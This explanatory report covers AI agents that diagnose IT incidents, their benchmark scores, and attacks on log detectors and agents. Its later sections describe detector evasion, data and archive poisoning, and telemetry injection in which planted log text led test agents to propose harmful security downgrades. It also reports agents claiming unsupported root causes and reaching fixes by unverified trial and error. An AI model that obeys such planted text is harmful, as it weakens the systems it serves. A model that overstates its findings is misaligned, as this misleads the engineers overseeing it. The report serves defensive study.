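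Incident reports drafted by AI need careful review. Palcuie's team has Claude draft them from chat messages and call transcripts, which saves a tedious job. He finds the drafts about 80% right and easy to believe, but Claude tends to name one root cause when several things contributed. It also doesn't know a system's unwritten history, such as why nobody tested the backup database. The team now tells Claude to leave a to-do note wherever it is unsure, and a report becomes official only once people have resolved every note. Palcuie warns that unreviewed drafts spread errors through a company, and an agent that later retrieves one will treat its errors as fact. An outsider who can corrupt the archive could plant such errors deliberately.

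### How AIOpsLab and OpenRCA test agents

Microsoft researchers created two of the best-known benchmarks. *AIOpsLab* (2025) runs working cloud applications, sends them simulated user traffic and introduces a fault. The agent can query the live system and change it. AIOpsLab scores four tasks:

- Detection means noticing that something is wrong, such as failing checkouts.
- Localisation means finding the faulty part, in this case the discount database.
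- Diagnosis means explaining the fault, here the missing index.
- Mitigation, or repair, means getting the service working again.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests agents on recorded telemetry. It contains 335 failures from three business systems and more than 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. The agent writes and runs code to search the files. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), it must identify the component, reason and starting time of one or two root causes within a 30-minute window. An answer with any wrong element scores zero. OpenRCA can't test repairs because the failures ended long ago.

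The scores at launch were low. In January 2025 the best OpenRCA result was 11.34%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an agent Microsoft had designed for the task, and GPT-4o scored 8.96%. In their March 2025 conference talk *From Chaos to Confidence*, IBM researchers Arora and Bhavya (2025) reported that AI models resolved 13.8% of more than 50 scenarios on a live test system.

Clark and colleagues criticise AIOpsLab's use of fixed labels to score diagnoses, because in their experience agents often give a correct answer that doesn't match the label. SREGym uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to mark each diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions about the fault's location, its details and the extent of the damage. The model's marks agreed with a human expert's on 95% of a sample of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also powers two of the agent configurations in the test, and a marker based on GPT-5.4 agreed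 with it 88% of the time. SREGym scores repairs using program checks on the running system rather than a language model.

### Why a good diagnosis and a good repair can come apart

AIOpsLab's early results show how much an agent's performance depends on the task. All four of these agents ran on GPT-4, and the figures come from Microsoft's *Leaderboard*:

| Agent | Detection | Localisation | Diagnosis | Repair |
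|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpsAgent | 100% | 60% | 83% | 67% |
| FLASH | 100% | 46% | 36% | 55% |
| ReAct | 77% | 54% | 45% | 36% |
| GPT-4 with a command shell | 69% | 62% | 41% | 27% |

The FLASH agent detected every fault but located fewer than half of them. It repaired more faults than it could explain, while GPT-4 with a command shell explained more than it repaired. The differences between agents may be partly due to chance. FLASH's exact diagnosis score of 36.36% matches 4 successes in 11 attempts, so one problem could change a score by nine percentage points.

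AIOpsLab also sets the four tasks as separate problems. In SREGym the same agent first submits a diagnosis and then attempts a repair, so it is possible to see whether one led to the other. These are the results without added disturbances, except in the last column:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
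| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 40.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 65.2% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3% | 60.6% | 32.9% | 30.4% |

Stratus with Sonnet had the highest repair score, but in nearly 24% of its runs it repaired the system without diagnosing the fault correctly. Across all agents, repairs succeeded 69% to 88% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 35% to 59% of the time after a wrong one.

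Clark and colleagues found that an agent could repair a fault after a wrong diagnosis in two ways. Sometimes it recognised a symptom and applied a fix that usually works for it. Other times it noticed that the failure had continued, formed a new explanation and tried again. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Trial and error does little harm on a test system, but in production each failed attempt changes a service that is already in trouble, and an engineer who approves the first recommendation may be approving the wrong fix.

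### Scores in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 has solved 34.9% of the cases in OpenRCA, according to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page that lists only that model. This is about three times the best score at launch. Some of the difficulty may come from flaws in the benchmark. Traversal, which promotes a competing benchmark, argues in *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* that some cases lack the evidence needed to reach the expected answer.

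A single OpenRCA score also combines results from a bank, a telecoms company and an online marketplace, which differ in difficulty. Engineers often take a benchmark's overall winner as a recommendation for their own system, so Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) checked OpenRCA and two other benchmark families in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*. As the title suggests, the overall winner may not be the best choice for a particular system.

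Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests how well agents diagnose Kubernetes incidents. In one incident, a network rule blocked all traffic to a shop's front end, and the agent had to name that rule. The scoring deducts points for naming extra causes, so an agent can't succeed by listing everything that looks odd. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 46%. Taking more turns did not necessarily help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns for its 46%.

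ORCA-Bench gives lower figures. Its best models identified the root cause in 25% of incidents.

A perfect score on *RCA Bench*, a test from the telemetry software vendor Edge Delta, is weak evidence of how well a model would diagnose harder incidents. The newest models score highest, with 1.000 for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and 0.991 for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-5.5 scores 0.917, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.925 despite scoring 30% on ITBench-AA. Edge Delta's problems or its marking must therefore be much easier than ITBench-AA's. The ITBench-AA scores predate the strongest current models and probably understate what those models can do.

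SREGym suggests that agents find unfamiliar kinds of fault harder to handle. Of its 90 problems, 34 come directly from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench. Without disturbances, Claude Code, Codex and Stratus (running Sonnet) each diagnosed and repaired 58% to 64% of these. They managed 15% to 28% on 13 problems of kinds that the older benchmarks lack, including disk faults and failures with several interacting causes. Claude Code's result on those 13 rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when Clark and colleagues added disturbances, which is more likely to be chance than a real benefit. The exact figures for the 13 are therefore uncertain, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar faults is still large for all three agents.

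Palcuie similarly complains that some tests in this field give the model a neatly packaged problem in a clean prompt, which an on-call engineer woken at 3 a.m. doesn't get.

### How diagnoses go wrong without an attacker

One SREGym problem shows how an agent can stop too soon. In a demonstration shop, the front end had lost the setting for the shopping-cart service's address, so customers' cart requests failed. The test also included an unrelated memory shortage. One agent, Stratus, began by listing the running programs, all of which looked healthy. It then noticed a tight memory limit on the product catalogue, changed it, and never checked the cart address. Another, Codex, had access to the same records but began with traces of the failing cart requests, found the missing setting and restored it.

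Agents often started from the wrong anomaly. Clark and colleagues report that every agent they tested treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several cases, the agent had already found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit that anomaly. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* describes the same behaviour in the OpenRCA agent, which also often left some files unread.

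Mistaking correlation for cause is harder to catch because the correlation in the records is real, as it was when Claude diagnosed a failed cache at Anthropic as a capacity shortage. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to count requests where they enter the system. That count would rise along with the errors if customers were sending more requests, but not if a failed cache were only adding work inside the system. Claude can run such a query in seconds, but it has to doubt its first explanation enough to think of running it.

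Agents also submit causes that the records don't support. In ORCA-Bench, models gave an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Correct answers can lack support too. *DataTrace* (2026) cites results from OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark that checks each step of the reasoning from fault to symptom, where a large share of correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence. It also cites a related result from software repair, where 0.5% to 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, reached a working fix by a chaotic or unverified route. Benchmarks that mark only the final answer count these as successes. An engineer who sees a correct conclusion backed by false reasons may trust the agent's later reasoning too much.

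In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) examined both the reasoning and the answers of six open models on OpenRCA and a second set of real failures. They identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure, some of which predict whether the final answer will be right. A team could in principle watch for those predictive failures and stop an investigation early, but another language model labelled the reasoning failures and may have mislabelled some.

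Agents sometimes misdiagnose an incident because they never check the records that would reveal its cause. Clark and colleagues made a disk return occasional read errors. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the way the application handled errors. No diagnosis scored above 0.22, and passing required about 0.78. None of the agents checked the operating system's messages or the disk's health report. The application's logs, however, contained many errors that supported the wrong diagnosis.

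A fix can also remove the symptom and leave the cause in place. In another SREGym problem, one service waited only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retried up to 30 times. Under heavy load, a brief slowdown made every request time out and retry at once, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the slowdown ended. Restarting the services or reducing traffic could end the overload, but it could return the next time traffic rose unless the settings were changed. The agents usually found one of the two interacting causes, and none found both. Restarts are also a common fix. The command group that Claude Code and Codex used to restart services made up 29% to 40% of their changes. If the shop's agent had restarted the discount database, errors might have dropped briefly while the queue of lookups refilled, and an engineer watching the graph for two minutes could have closed the incident.

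### Where Claude helps at Anthropic, and where it fails

Palcuie's March 2026 talk is an unusually detailed first-hand account of using an agent in real incidents. He uses a US Air Force colonel's scheme to divide the work into observing, orienting (forming an idea of what the observations mean), deciding and acting. He calls Claude superhuman at observing because it runs many queries in parallel, makes almost no mistakes in the query language and doesn't get bored after 4,000 log lines. Since about January he has consulted Claude before checking his own dashboards.

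Palcuie's best example apart from the fraud case involves a program that kept crashing in production. A colleague two or three months into the job, with no on-call training, gave Claude the logs. Claude identified the file, the line number and the failed check before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the same logs. It then counted the crashes, found that they affected two kinds of hardware, and checked whether a new release had preceded them.

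He recommends giving the agent the exact query behind an alarm as soon as the alarm fires. That way, the initial investigation is done by the time an engineer reaches a computer five or ten minutes later. He also has Claude use a request's ID to trace it through several systems, which used to require opening a separate window for each system. Even then, he sometimes has to verify what Claude reports.

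Palcuie considers Claude dangerous at the orienting stage, and his main evidence is the failed cache. When Claude looks through recent changes, it also tends to report that it has found the root cause when it has only found three candidates. If a change is easy to undo, Palcuie undoes it and watches whether the errors fall. This is often the fastest test, but if the fault happens to clear up at the same moment for another reason, the change will wrongly appear to be the cause. He describes Claude's ability in the remaining stages as murky and places his team at a level of automation where people and AI share the response.

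Palcuie works for the company that sells Claude, so his criticism is more credible than his praise. He chose his examples for a talk and doesn't say how often Claude's diagnoses were right. Newer models may also orient better than the ones he used. His account still agrees on the main point with the SREGym results, in which agents had no trouble collecting records but went wrong when they had to choose between explanations.

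### Outages from AI-chosen changes

None of these studies and accounts gives a first-hand report of an outage that an AI-chosen operational change caused or made worse. Palcuie describes wrong diagnoses that he caught himself. Krafton's Junghun Kim warns of the risk but doesn't report a case. Clark and colleagues come closest, writing that major services have already suffered outages from AI-generated code and citing a March 2026 press report about Amazon. But they give no details of the outages, and faulty AI-written code is a different problem from a restart or rollback that an agent chose during an incident.

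This does not show that such outages are rare, because companies that require approval for every change will tend to record a bad one as the approver's decision. Benchmarks don't show how often changes do harm either, because repair scores count both useless and harmful changes as failures. Bilal and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run without supervision.

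A convincing account would have to show which change the AI chose, what it had read beforehand, and whether a person approved it. It would also need an estimate of how the incident would have gone without the change, which is difficult to make because the system was already failing when the AI started work.

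## Padded logs, poisoned training data and corrupted incident archives

Detectors rely on statistics, such as how often an event occurs, and agents look up old runbooks and incident reports. An outsider who can shift those statistics or add to those documents can hide an attack or steer a diagnosis without writing anything that looks like an instruction.

Attacks on a running detector have to continue for as long as the attacker wants to stay hidden. Attacks on what the software learns or looks up can affect its decisions months later. The access they require also differs:

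| Attack | What the attacker needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding an attack with ordinary events | Normal use of the system | Measured |
| Learning to write log lines that look normal | A copy of the detector, or its live scores | Measured |
| Dropping or rewriting log lines | Control of part of the logging pipeline | Measured |
| Making an activity common before retraining | Normal use over weeks or months | Partly measured |
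| Getting examples mislabelled | Influence over labels or operators' feedback | Measured for log detectors with random errors only |
| Corrupting runbooks, or blocking answers | A way to add documents to the archive | Shown for general assistants, argued for operations |
| Making a bad fix look successful | Influence over recorded outcomes | Argued only |

### Hiding an event in an average

Some detectors convert each event into a vector *eᵢ* with a weight *wᵢ*, and describe a whole session by the weighted average:

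```
v = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ
```

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen staff login at the online shop to export the customer list. The session contains the export, a suspicious event with a weight of 5, and five ordinary page views with a weight of 1 each. The export has half the total weight, so it strongly affects *v*. If the intruder views 45 more pages before logging out, the total weight rises to 55 and the export's share falls to 9%. The log still records the export, but *v* is now close to the average for an ordinary session.

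A heavier weight for rare events helps less than one might expect. In NLLog, the classifier built by Ndichu and colleagues, a sentence's weight is the average over its words of

```
log( N / (1 + number of sentences containing the word) )
```

where *N* is the number of sentences in the logs used to set the weights. If there are a million sentences, a word found in nine of them scores 11.5 and a word found in 99,999 scores 2.3. The first word is 10,000 times rarer but counts only five times as much, and an intruder can cancel that advantage with a few dozen page views.

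This padding requires no special access. Ndichu and colleagues assume an attacker who can generate log entries through normal use and choose values such as filenames, but can't switch off logging or change the program's fixed wording. They inserted ordinary lines into anomalous sessions and measured how many of those sessions NLLog still detected. At 50% padding, recall fell from 100% to 93.5% on the HDFS logs and stayed above 92% on BGL. The false-alarm rate on HDFS remained about 0.01%, so a team that judged the detector only by its false alarms would not notice the drop in recall.

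The loss is modest, but the test used far less padding than the intruder in the example, who added 45 events to a session of six. Ndichu and colleagues themselves describe averaging as inherently vulnerable to flooding. A limit on session length would catch crude padding, but it would also raise alarms about staff who are having a busy day.

Padding also weakened the explanation that NLLog gives an analyst, which is a list of up to 15 sentences that contributed most to the alarm. In the BGL sessions tested, the list always included at least one line labelled anomalous when there was no padding, but did so 90% of the time at 25% padding. These percentages move in steps of ten, which suggests that they come from a small number of sessions.

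### Mimicry on individual machines

Security tools that watch individual machines often build a provenance graph, which links each program to the files it opened and the addresses it contacted. An intruder can add harmless activity so that the part of the graph that records the attack resembles normal work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on host machines, cites a study in which such mimicry evaded every graph-based detector tested without changing what the attack achieved. The records remained accurate, so a check for tampered logs would have found nothing wrong. The survey also cites an analysis of fixed rules, in which small changes to a command evaded many public detection rules.

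Later papers report that some detectors resist mimicry. *ProvAgent* (2026) lists three detectors, StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, as highly vulnerable, but reports stable results for its own. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) explains much of the difference. The best-known mimicry attack targets detectors that compare whole regions of the graph, and it is largely ineffective against those that judge each program or connection separately. Adding harmless activity changes the summary of a region but not the malicious program's own actions. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) tested a detector with conservative rules that still apply when an attacker adds normal behaviour, and mimicry did not affect it either.

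All three papers tested their own detectors, using an attack designed mostly for a different kind of detector. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* acknowledges that attacks adapted to the finer-grained designs still need to be tested. So far, these detectors are known to resist only one attack, and an intruder who has studied them may do better.

### Learning what the detector accepts

*Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data* (Steverson, Mullin and Ahiskali, 2020) describes an early experiment on log detectors. The researchers used login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has published 58 days of them at four to eight million lines a day. They trained a detector on one day's records to predict each word in a line from the words before it. The detector gave lines with less predictable words higher anomaly scores.

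The simulated attacker had a copy of this detector but could only submit lines and read the scores. It did not have the detector's training data. It began with half a percent of the records from a day six weeks later, with the entries in each column shuffled so that the names were real but the combinations were not. A second neural network then learned to write fake login records by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Each round had three steps:

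1. The network wrote a complete line.
2. For each word, it finished the line 50 times from that point, and the detector scored the results.
3. Words that led to lower scores than the recent average became more likely in future lines, and the others became less likely.

Steverson and colleagues measured the result by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake line gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Before the reinforcement learning, every detector scored above 0.99. After 100,000 rounds, the basic detector scored 0.165, so it rated the fake line more normal than the real one in about 83% of comparisons.

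They repeated the attack on detectors with different amounts of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off part of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one connection. They also measured how well each detector distinguished ordinary logins from those of a red team, meaning people hired to play the attacker:

| Dropout | AUC on fake lines, after the attack | AUC on red-team logins |
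|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.165 | 0.991 |
| 10% | 0.272 | 0.992 |
| 30% | 0.329 | 0.992 |
| 50% | 0.277 | 0.990 |
| 70% | 0.422 | 0.987 |
| 90% | 0.680 | 0.933 |

Only the detector with 90% dropout did better than chance against the fakes, but it was also the worst at its normal task. The share of comparisons in which a red-team login looked less suspicious than an ordinary one rose from 0.9% to 6.7%, which matters a great deal when there are millions of ordinary logins a day.

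The attack is less practical than the scores suggest. With 50 completions for every word over 100,000 rounds, it needs tens of millions of scores. An attacker could get these from a stolen copy, but would be conspicuous sending that many lines through a live system. The fake lines also didn't have to accomplish anything. A real intruder has to log in to a particular machine with a particular account, and Steverson and colleagues did not test whether their method could disguise that.

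### Dropping and rewriting log lines

Padding is less useful against a detector such as DeepLog, because one unexpected event anywhere in a session raises an alarm however many ordinary events surround it. The attacker has to remove or disguise that event. In *Real-Time Evasion Attacks against Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection from Distributed System Logs*, Herath, Yang and Yan (2021) assume an attacker who can intercept event numbers between the parser and the detector.

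Herath and colleagues' method decides whether to drop each event, replace it or let it through. With *L* kinds of event there are *L* + 1 options, and each choice affects at least the next *m* predictions, where *m* is the number of events the detector considers at once. Trying every combination would mean checking (*L* + 1)^*m* possibilities, or about 590 trillion for the 29 kinds of event in their HDFS example and a window of ten. The attacker also can't wait to see later events, so they used reinforcement learning to train a model that chooses immediately. They report that it significantly reduced the share of anomalies caught by DeepLog and by an autoencoder, a network that flags sequences it can't reconstruct accurately.

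Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Attacks to Log-based Anomaly Detection*, give figures for simpler changes to the HDFS logs. They altered about 5% of the test lines at random, or the 6% that were warnings, and left the training data clean. These are the F1 scores for three of their eight attacks:

| Detector | Original logs | Events repeated | Events reordered | Warnings disguised |
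|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogCluster | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| DeepLog | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| LogRobust | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Disguising a warning meant changing its opening words so that the parser matched it to a low-risk template. This did the most damage to every detector, because it removed the evidence before the detector received it. Reordering had no effect on the first three detectors but affected DeepLog and LogRobust, which use the order of events.

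Repeating events is the only one of these changes that an outsider could plausibly cause through normal use, and it lowered the detector's score by at most 0.05. But Huang and colleagues picked the events at random, whereas an attacker would target the session they wanted to hide. Someone who can rewrite warnings already controls part of the logging pipeline, so the team would have other problems besides the detector.

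### When retraining makes an attack normal

Retraining on recent logs, the usual remedy for drift, lets an outsider influence what the detector treats as normal. Suppose the shop's detector raises an alarm when daily exports of customer records exceed the previous week's peak by 20%, and that peak is 100 records. An intruder who raises the peak by 19% a week never triggers the alarm, and after 14 weeks can export more than 1,100 records a day. A detector still using the original peak would have raised an alarm in the second week.

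Researchers have studied this kind of poisoning for longer than they have studied language models, but less thoroughly than evasion. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues, who shifted statistical detectors' learned model of normal behaviour, and by Kravchik and colleagues, who attacked detectors that learn continuously from industrial equipment. It also notes that many organisations retrain only occasionally, from archived data that somebody has selected. Results for continuous learning may not apply to them.

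Leaving a gap between the training data and the present can slow an attacker down by giving the team time to discover abuse before the model learns from it. *Facade* (2024) tested gaps of 0, 180 and 365 days in a detector that looks for insiders misusing their access at Google. The detector performed similarly with all three at the very low false-alarm rates where it operates. *Facade* also copied the events of a simulated attack into the training data and labelled them as natural. The detector still found the attack with up to four copies, at an audit rate of 1 in 100,000.

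These results are encouraging but limited. An intruder who repeats an activity every day for three months leaves about 90 copies, and the designers conclude that the detector depends on most of its history being harmless. Facade also learns who normally uses what, and those patterns may change more slowly than the wording of log messages. A year-old detector would probably do badly on logs like BGL, where new templates kept appearing.

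Retraining can corrupt word weights as well. NLLog learns from a body of logs which words are rare, so an attacker who makes a suspicious word common there reduces its weight later. In the customer-list example, cutting the export's weight from 5 to 1 would reduce its share of the original six-event session from 50% to 17% without any padding. Ndichu and colleagues contaminated the logs used to calculate the weights but left the test sessions unchanged:

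| Logs | F1, clean weights | F1, contaminated weights | F1, frozen clean weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 99.81% | 99.79% | 99.81% |
| BGL | 97.72% | 97.51% | 97.72% |

The averages hardly changed, but NLLog's estimated probability of an anomaly changed by up to 0.78 for individual sessions on HDFS and 0.61 on BGL. A change that large always crosses the default alarm threshold of 0.5. HDFS recall fell from 100% to 99.97%, which means NLLog missed about one of the 3,368 anomalous test sessions. An attacker may need only one missed session, although the test doesn't show whether the attacker could choose which one.

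Freezing the weights after a clean initial period prevents this contamination because later logs can no longer change *wᵢ*. It doesn't help against padding, which adds terms to the sum without changing the weights. The export keeps its weight of 5, but 50 page views still reduce its share to 9%. Ndichu and colleagues therefore consider padding the greater threat in practice.

Xiao and colleagues note a related risk in their own evaluation. Some configurations took their vocabulary and word weights from the unlabelled logs they were about to score, so anyone who could influence those logs could change the vocabulary and weights without altering any labels. They did not test this possibility.

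### Poisoning through feedback

An attacker can use operators' feedback to train a detector to ignore an attack, even when every label is honest. Suppose an outsider repeatedly sets off the same alarm at the shop by doing something odd but harmless. Engineers correctly mark each one as a false alarm, and the detector learns to ignore that pattern. Later, the outsider carries out a real attack that produces the same pattern. An attacker who controls an operator's account could do this faster by marking real attacks as false alarms.

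Some detectors store past examples and retrain on them at every update so that they don't forget older behaviour. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains that the damage from one bad label compounds in these detectors because they relearn the error each time. The wrong labels in Le and Zhang's experiment were random, so their results don't show what deliberate mislabelling would do.

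Language models fine-tuned on security alerts have a similar weakness. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) notes that fine-tuning uses small, curated datasets, so an attacker needs to corrupt relatively little data. It also cites work in which the number of poisoned documents required stayed nearly constant as models and their training data grew, and warns that further training on clean data may not remove the effect of the poisoning. A team that uses a fine-tuned model should therefore keep track of who labelled the training examples.

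### Corrupted runbooks and incident reports

An agent that searches an archive can retrieve a false document long after someone wrote it. To mislead the agent, the document has to resemble a future alarm closely enough for the search to find it, and the model has to believe it. A false report in the shop's archive might describe discount lookups timing out and recommend turning off a security check. If the agent retrieves the report during the next real timeout, the symptoms will match and the recommendation will appear to come from the company's own experience.

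The most direct way to corrupt an incident archive is through write access to the company's wiki or ticket system, which many employees and contractors have. An outsider's text can enter the archive without that access if the company archives customer tickets or lets a model draft incident reports from chat messages and logs. The text may then remain in the archive after the company deletes the original log line.

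Bilal and colleagues describe runbooks and old incident reports as semi-trusted, meaning valuable but possibly outdated or corrupted. They recommend having someone review or sign documents and filtering search results by owner and age. Both filters can fail, since an insider may own the false document and a genuine new runbook looks as recent as a planted one.

They also describe jamming, in which an attacker adds documents that make the assistant refuse to answer. According to Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, the assistant gets stuck in refusal loops and incident response stalls when people most need it. A stalled assistant is easier to notice than one giving bad advice, but a team that depends on it may lose minutes deciding whether to rephrase the question, wait or investigate by hand.

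Bilal and colleagues say that research on document search for language models has demonstrated both poisoning and jamming, but they give no success rates for either attack against an operations assistant. They also say that few security tests are specific to this field. For poisoning, they propose measuring how often a planted document changes the agent's answer to the one the attacker wanted. For jamming, they propose counting refusals and measuring the time until the team's first useful action. A company could run both tests on a copy of its archive, and would learn more from them than from results for a general-purpose chatbot.

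### False records of success

Some systems also learn from whether their earlier recommendations worked. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rate. An attacker falsely reports that secure libraries have failed and a malicious one has succeeded, so the assistant begins recommending the malicious one to other users. The paper reports no measurements of such an attack.

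In operations, an attacker might manage this without falsifying any records. Suppose the shop's agent counts a fix as successful if errors stop within ten minutes. In past timeouts, restoring an index worked 8 times out of 10 and restarting the database worked 5 times out of 10. An outsider then causes 20 bursts of failing requests and stops each one just after the database restarts. Restarting now appears to have worked 25 times out of 30, or 83%, so the agent ranks it above restoring the index, which is the better fix.

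Success records can favour the wrong fix even without an attacker. In Clark and colleagues' tests, some successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. A system that recorded only whether the errors stopped would have counted those repairs as evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the events sent with those received, and checking whether one source accounts for most of the outcomes behind a recommendation. The first check would miss the staged restarts because every record is genuine. The second would catch them only if the failing requests came from a few identifiable accounts or addresses. Waiting longer before counting a fix as successful and requiring evidence of what it changed would also help, though the agent would then learn more slowly from real incidents.

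## How text planted in logs leads an agent to a harmful fix

In telemetry injection, an outsider uses a company's public website to plant text in its records and so choose the fix that an agent recommends. Pasquini and colleagues tested this method in a study released as a preprint in August 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. In 180 trials on test systems, agents proposed the attacker's harmful fix about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the method works on unprotected agents, but weaker evidence of how often it would work against a company's live systems.

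### What the attacker needs

The attacker in the study is an ordinary visitor, with no special account and no program running inside the company. They don't know which agent or model the company uses, which of their inputs the system records, or whether an engineer has to approve each fix. They can only open pages, submit forms and send requests to the public interface.

The target has to meet three conditions:

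- It uses an agent to diagnose faults.
- It has a website or other interface open to the public.
- At least one record that the agent can read includes something a visitor sent.

Pasquini and colleagues say that any company meeting the first condition will generally meet the last one too.

The attacker wants the company to weaken its own security. At the online shop, an agent might recommend replacing the discount database with an older version that has a known security hole. An engineer or a second agent makes the change, and the attacker breaks in through the hole. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same method to cause an outage or hide a real incident, but they did not test either.

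Earlier studies assumed a much stronger attacker. Pasquini and colleagues cite two in which the attacker misled network-defence software trained by reinforcement learning. Molina-Markham and colleagues assumed the attacker already had high privileges inside the network. Burbano and colleagues assumed the attacker had partly broken in and could create or alter logs and alerts at will. An outsider has to get the company's own software to write the record, and can't control the wording around the planted text.

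### How this differs from log forgery

Log forgery is an older attack that breaks the format of a log. For example, a visitor might put a line break in a username. The logging program then writes the rest of the name on a new line, where it looks like a separate entry from the company's software. Other versions cut entries short or insert control characters. Attackers usually want to hide an intrusion or confuse the people who investigate it later. Programmers can prevent log forgery by removing or encoding the special characters.

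Telemetry injection leaves the format intact. At the shop, the resulting line might look like this:

```
14:20:11 ERROR checkout: unknown discount code "[text the visitor typed]"
```

This line is an accurate record, because somebody did submit that text and the shop did reject it. Encoding line breaks would not prevent the attack, which depends only on what the words mean. A parser that knows the template would put the text in the correct field. But when a language model reads the whole line, nothing reliably stops it from treating the visitor's words as a finding by the shop's software.

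The attack is also harder to set up than most prompt injections that researchers study. In those, the attacker usually controls a whole web page or document that the model will read. Here the attacker has to find a field that the system records, and the agent has to come across that record among all the others.

### How errors carry the text and start the agent

Failed requests usually leave more of a visitor's text in the logs than successful ones, so an outsider can plant text by requesting a page or user that doesn't exist.

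Pasquini and colleagues automated this with a tool called AIOpsDoom. One part explores the website and lists the kinds of request it accepts. The other, a fuzzer, sends faulty versions of those requests with the planted text in the fields a visitor can change. The attacker doesn't need to know which fields the system records, because the tool tries them all. In one example run on a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text.

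The failed requests can also set off the alarm that starts the agent. In the main trials, the alarm went off when a system returned more than 100 "page not found" or "internal server error" responses in 60 seconds. An attacker who sets it off with "page not found" errors knows roughly what the alarm will be about and can write an explanation for it in advance.

Unlike an ordinary fault, this attack gives the agent a misleading explanation for the errors it causes. The agent starts with a real alarm, finds real errors in the logs, and then finds planted text that appears to explain them. The correct diagnosis would be that one visitor is sending many bad requests.

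### Why a false diagnosis can persuade an agent

The planted text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and a fix that seems to follow from it. A language model writes both, using the alarm the attacker expects, the harmful fix the attacker wants, and the results of a scan of the company's public services. Because of the scan, the text can name software that the company really runs.

Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In AI research, reward hacking means that a system scores well by taking a shortcut instead of doing what its designers wanted. The agent's task is to submit a cause and a fix, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut by planting both in the logs. The name is rather loose, since nothing scores the agent while it investigates an incident, and the attack is closer to planting evidence for an investigator who wants to finish quickly.

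An ordinary prompt injection is meant to replace the model's task with a different one, and developers train models to resist that. A false diagnosis planted in the logs doesn't change the task. The agent still tries to repair the system, so its behaviour looks normal to anyone watching, even though it is acting on false evidence.

In one of the researchers' trials, the agent first checked metrics for network errors, lost data and memory use. It found nothing unusual, so it turned to the web server's logs, which contained the planted text. In a published sample of its reasoning, the agent studied by Pasquini and colleagues noted before reading the logs that the metrics hadn't shown a cause. After reading them, it wrote that the logs showed the cause, that this fitted the alarm, and that the next step was to submit the answer.

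The agent believed the planted explanation was confirmed because it fit the alarm, but the attacker had caused the alarm and written the explanation to fit it. Clark and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests without an attacker, where agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault.

The planted explanation doesn't have to be technically sound. In this example, the false cause was that the web server did not support the right version of its encryption software. That kind of mismatch normally ends a connection before the server can reply, so it would not produce "page not found" errors. In another case, the planted text included an instruction to "downgrade" the social network's web server to a release with a higher version number than the one it was running, and the agents proposed this change in all 20 trials. An engineer who knew the software could have spotted either mistake,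 but the agents made their false diagnoses more convincing by adding accurate details about the system.

### How the researchers tested the attack

The trials used three applications from AIOpsLab, Microsoft's benchmark. SocialNet is a social network made of more than 20 small services, AstronomyShop is an online shop, and HotelReservation takes hotel bookings. Each ran in its default configuration with no fault. Two agents from the same benchmark investigated the alarms. One used the standard ReAct pattern, and the other, FLASH, also supervises its own workflow and can learn from past failures. Both could run commands and read logs, metrics and traces.

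The agents ran on two OpenAI models, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The attacker pursued one of three harmful fixes:

- adding an untrusted package repository, a source from which the server would then install software;
- replacing a program with an older version that has known security holes;
- weakening a setting, for example by switching health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one.

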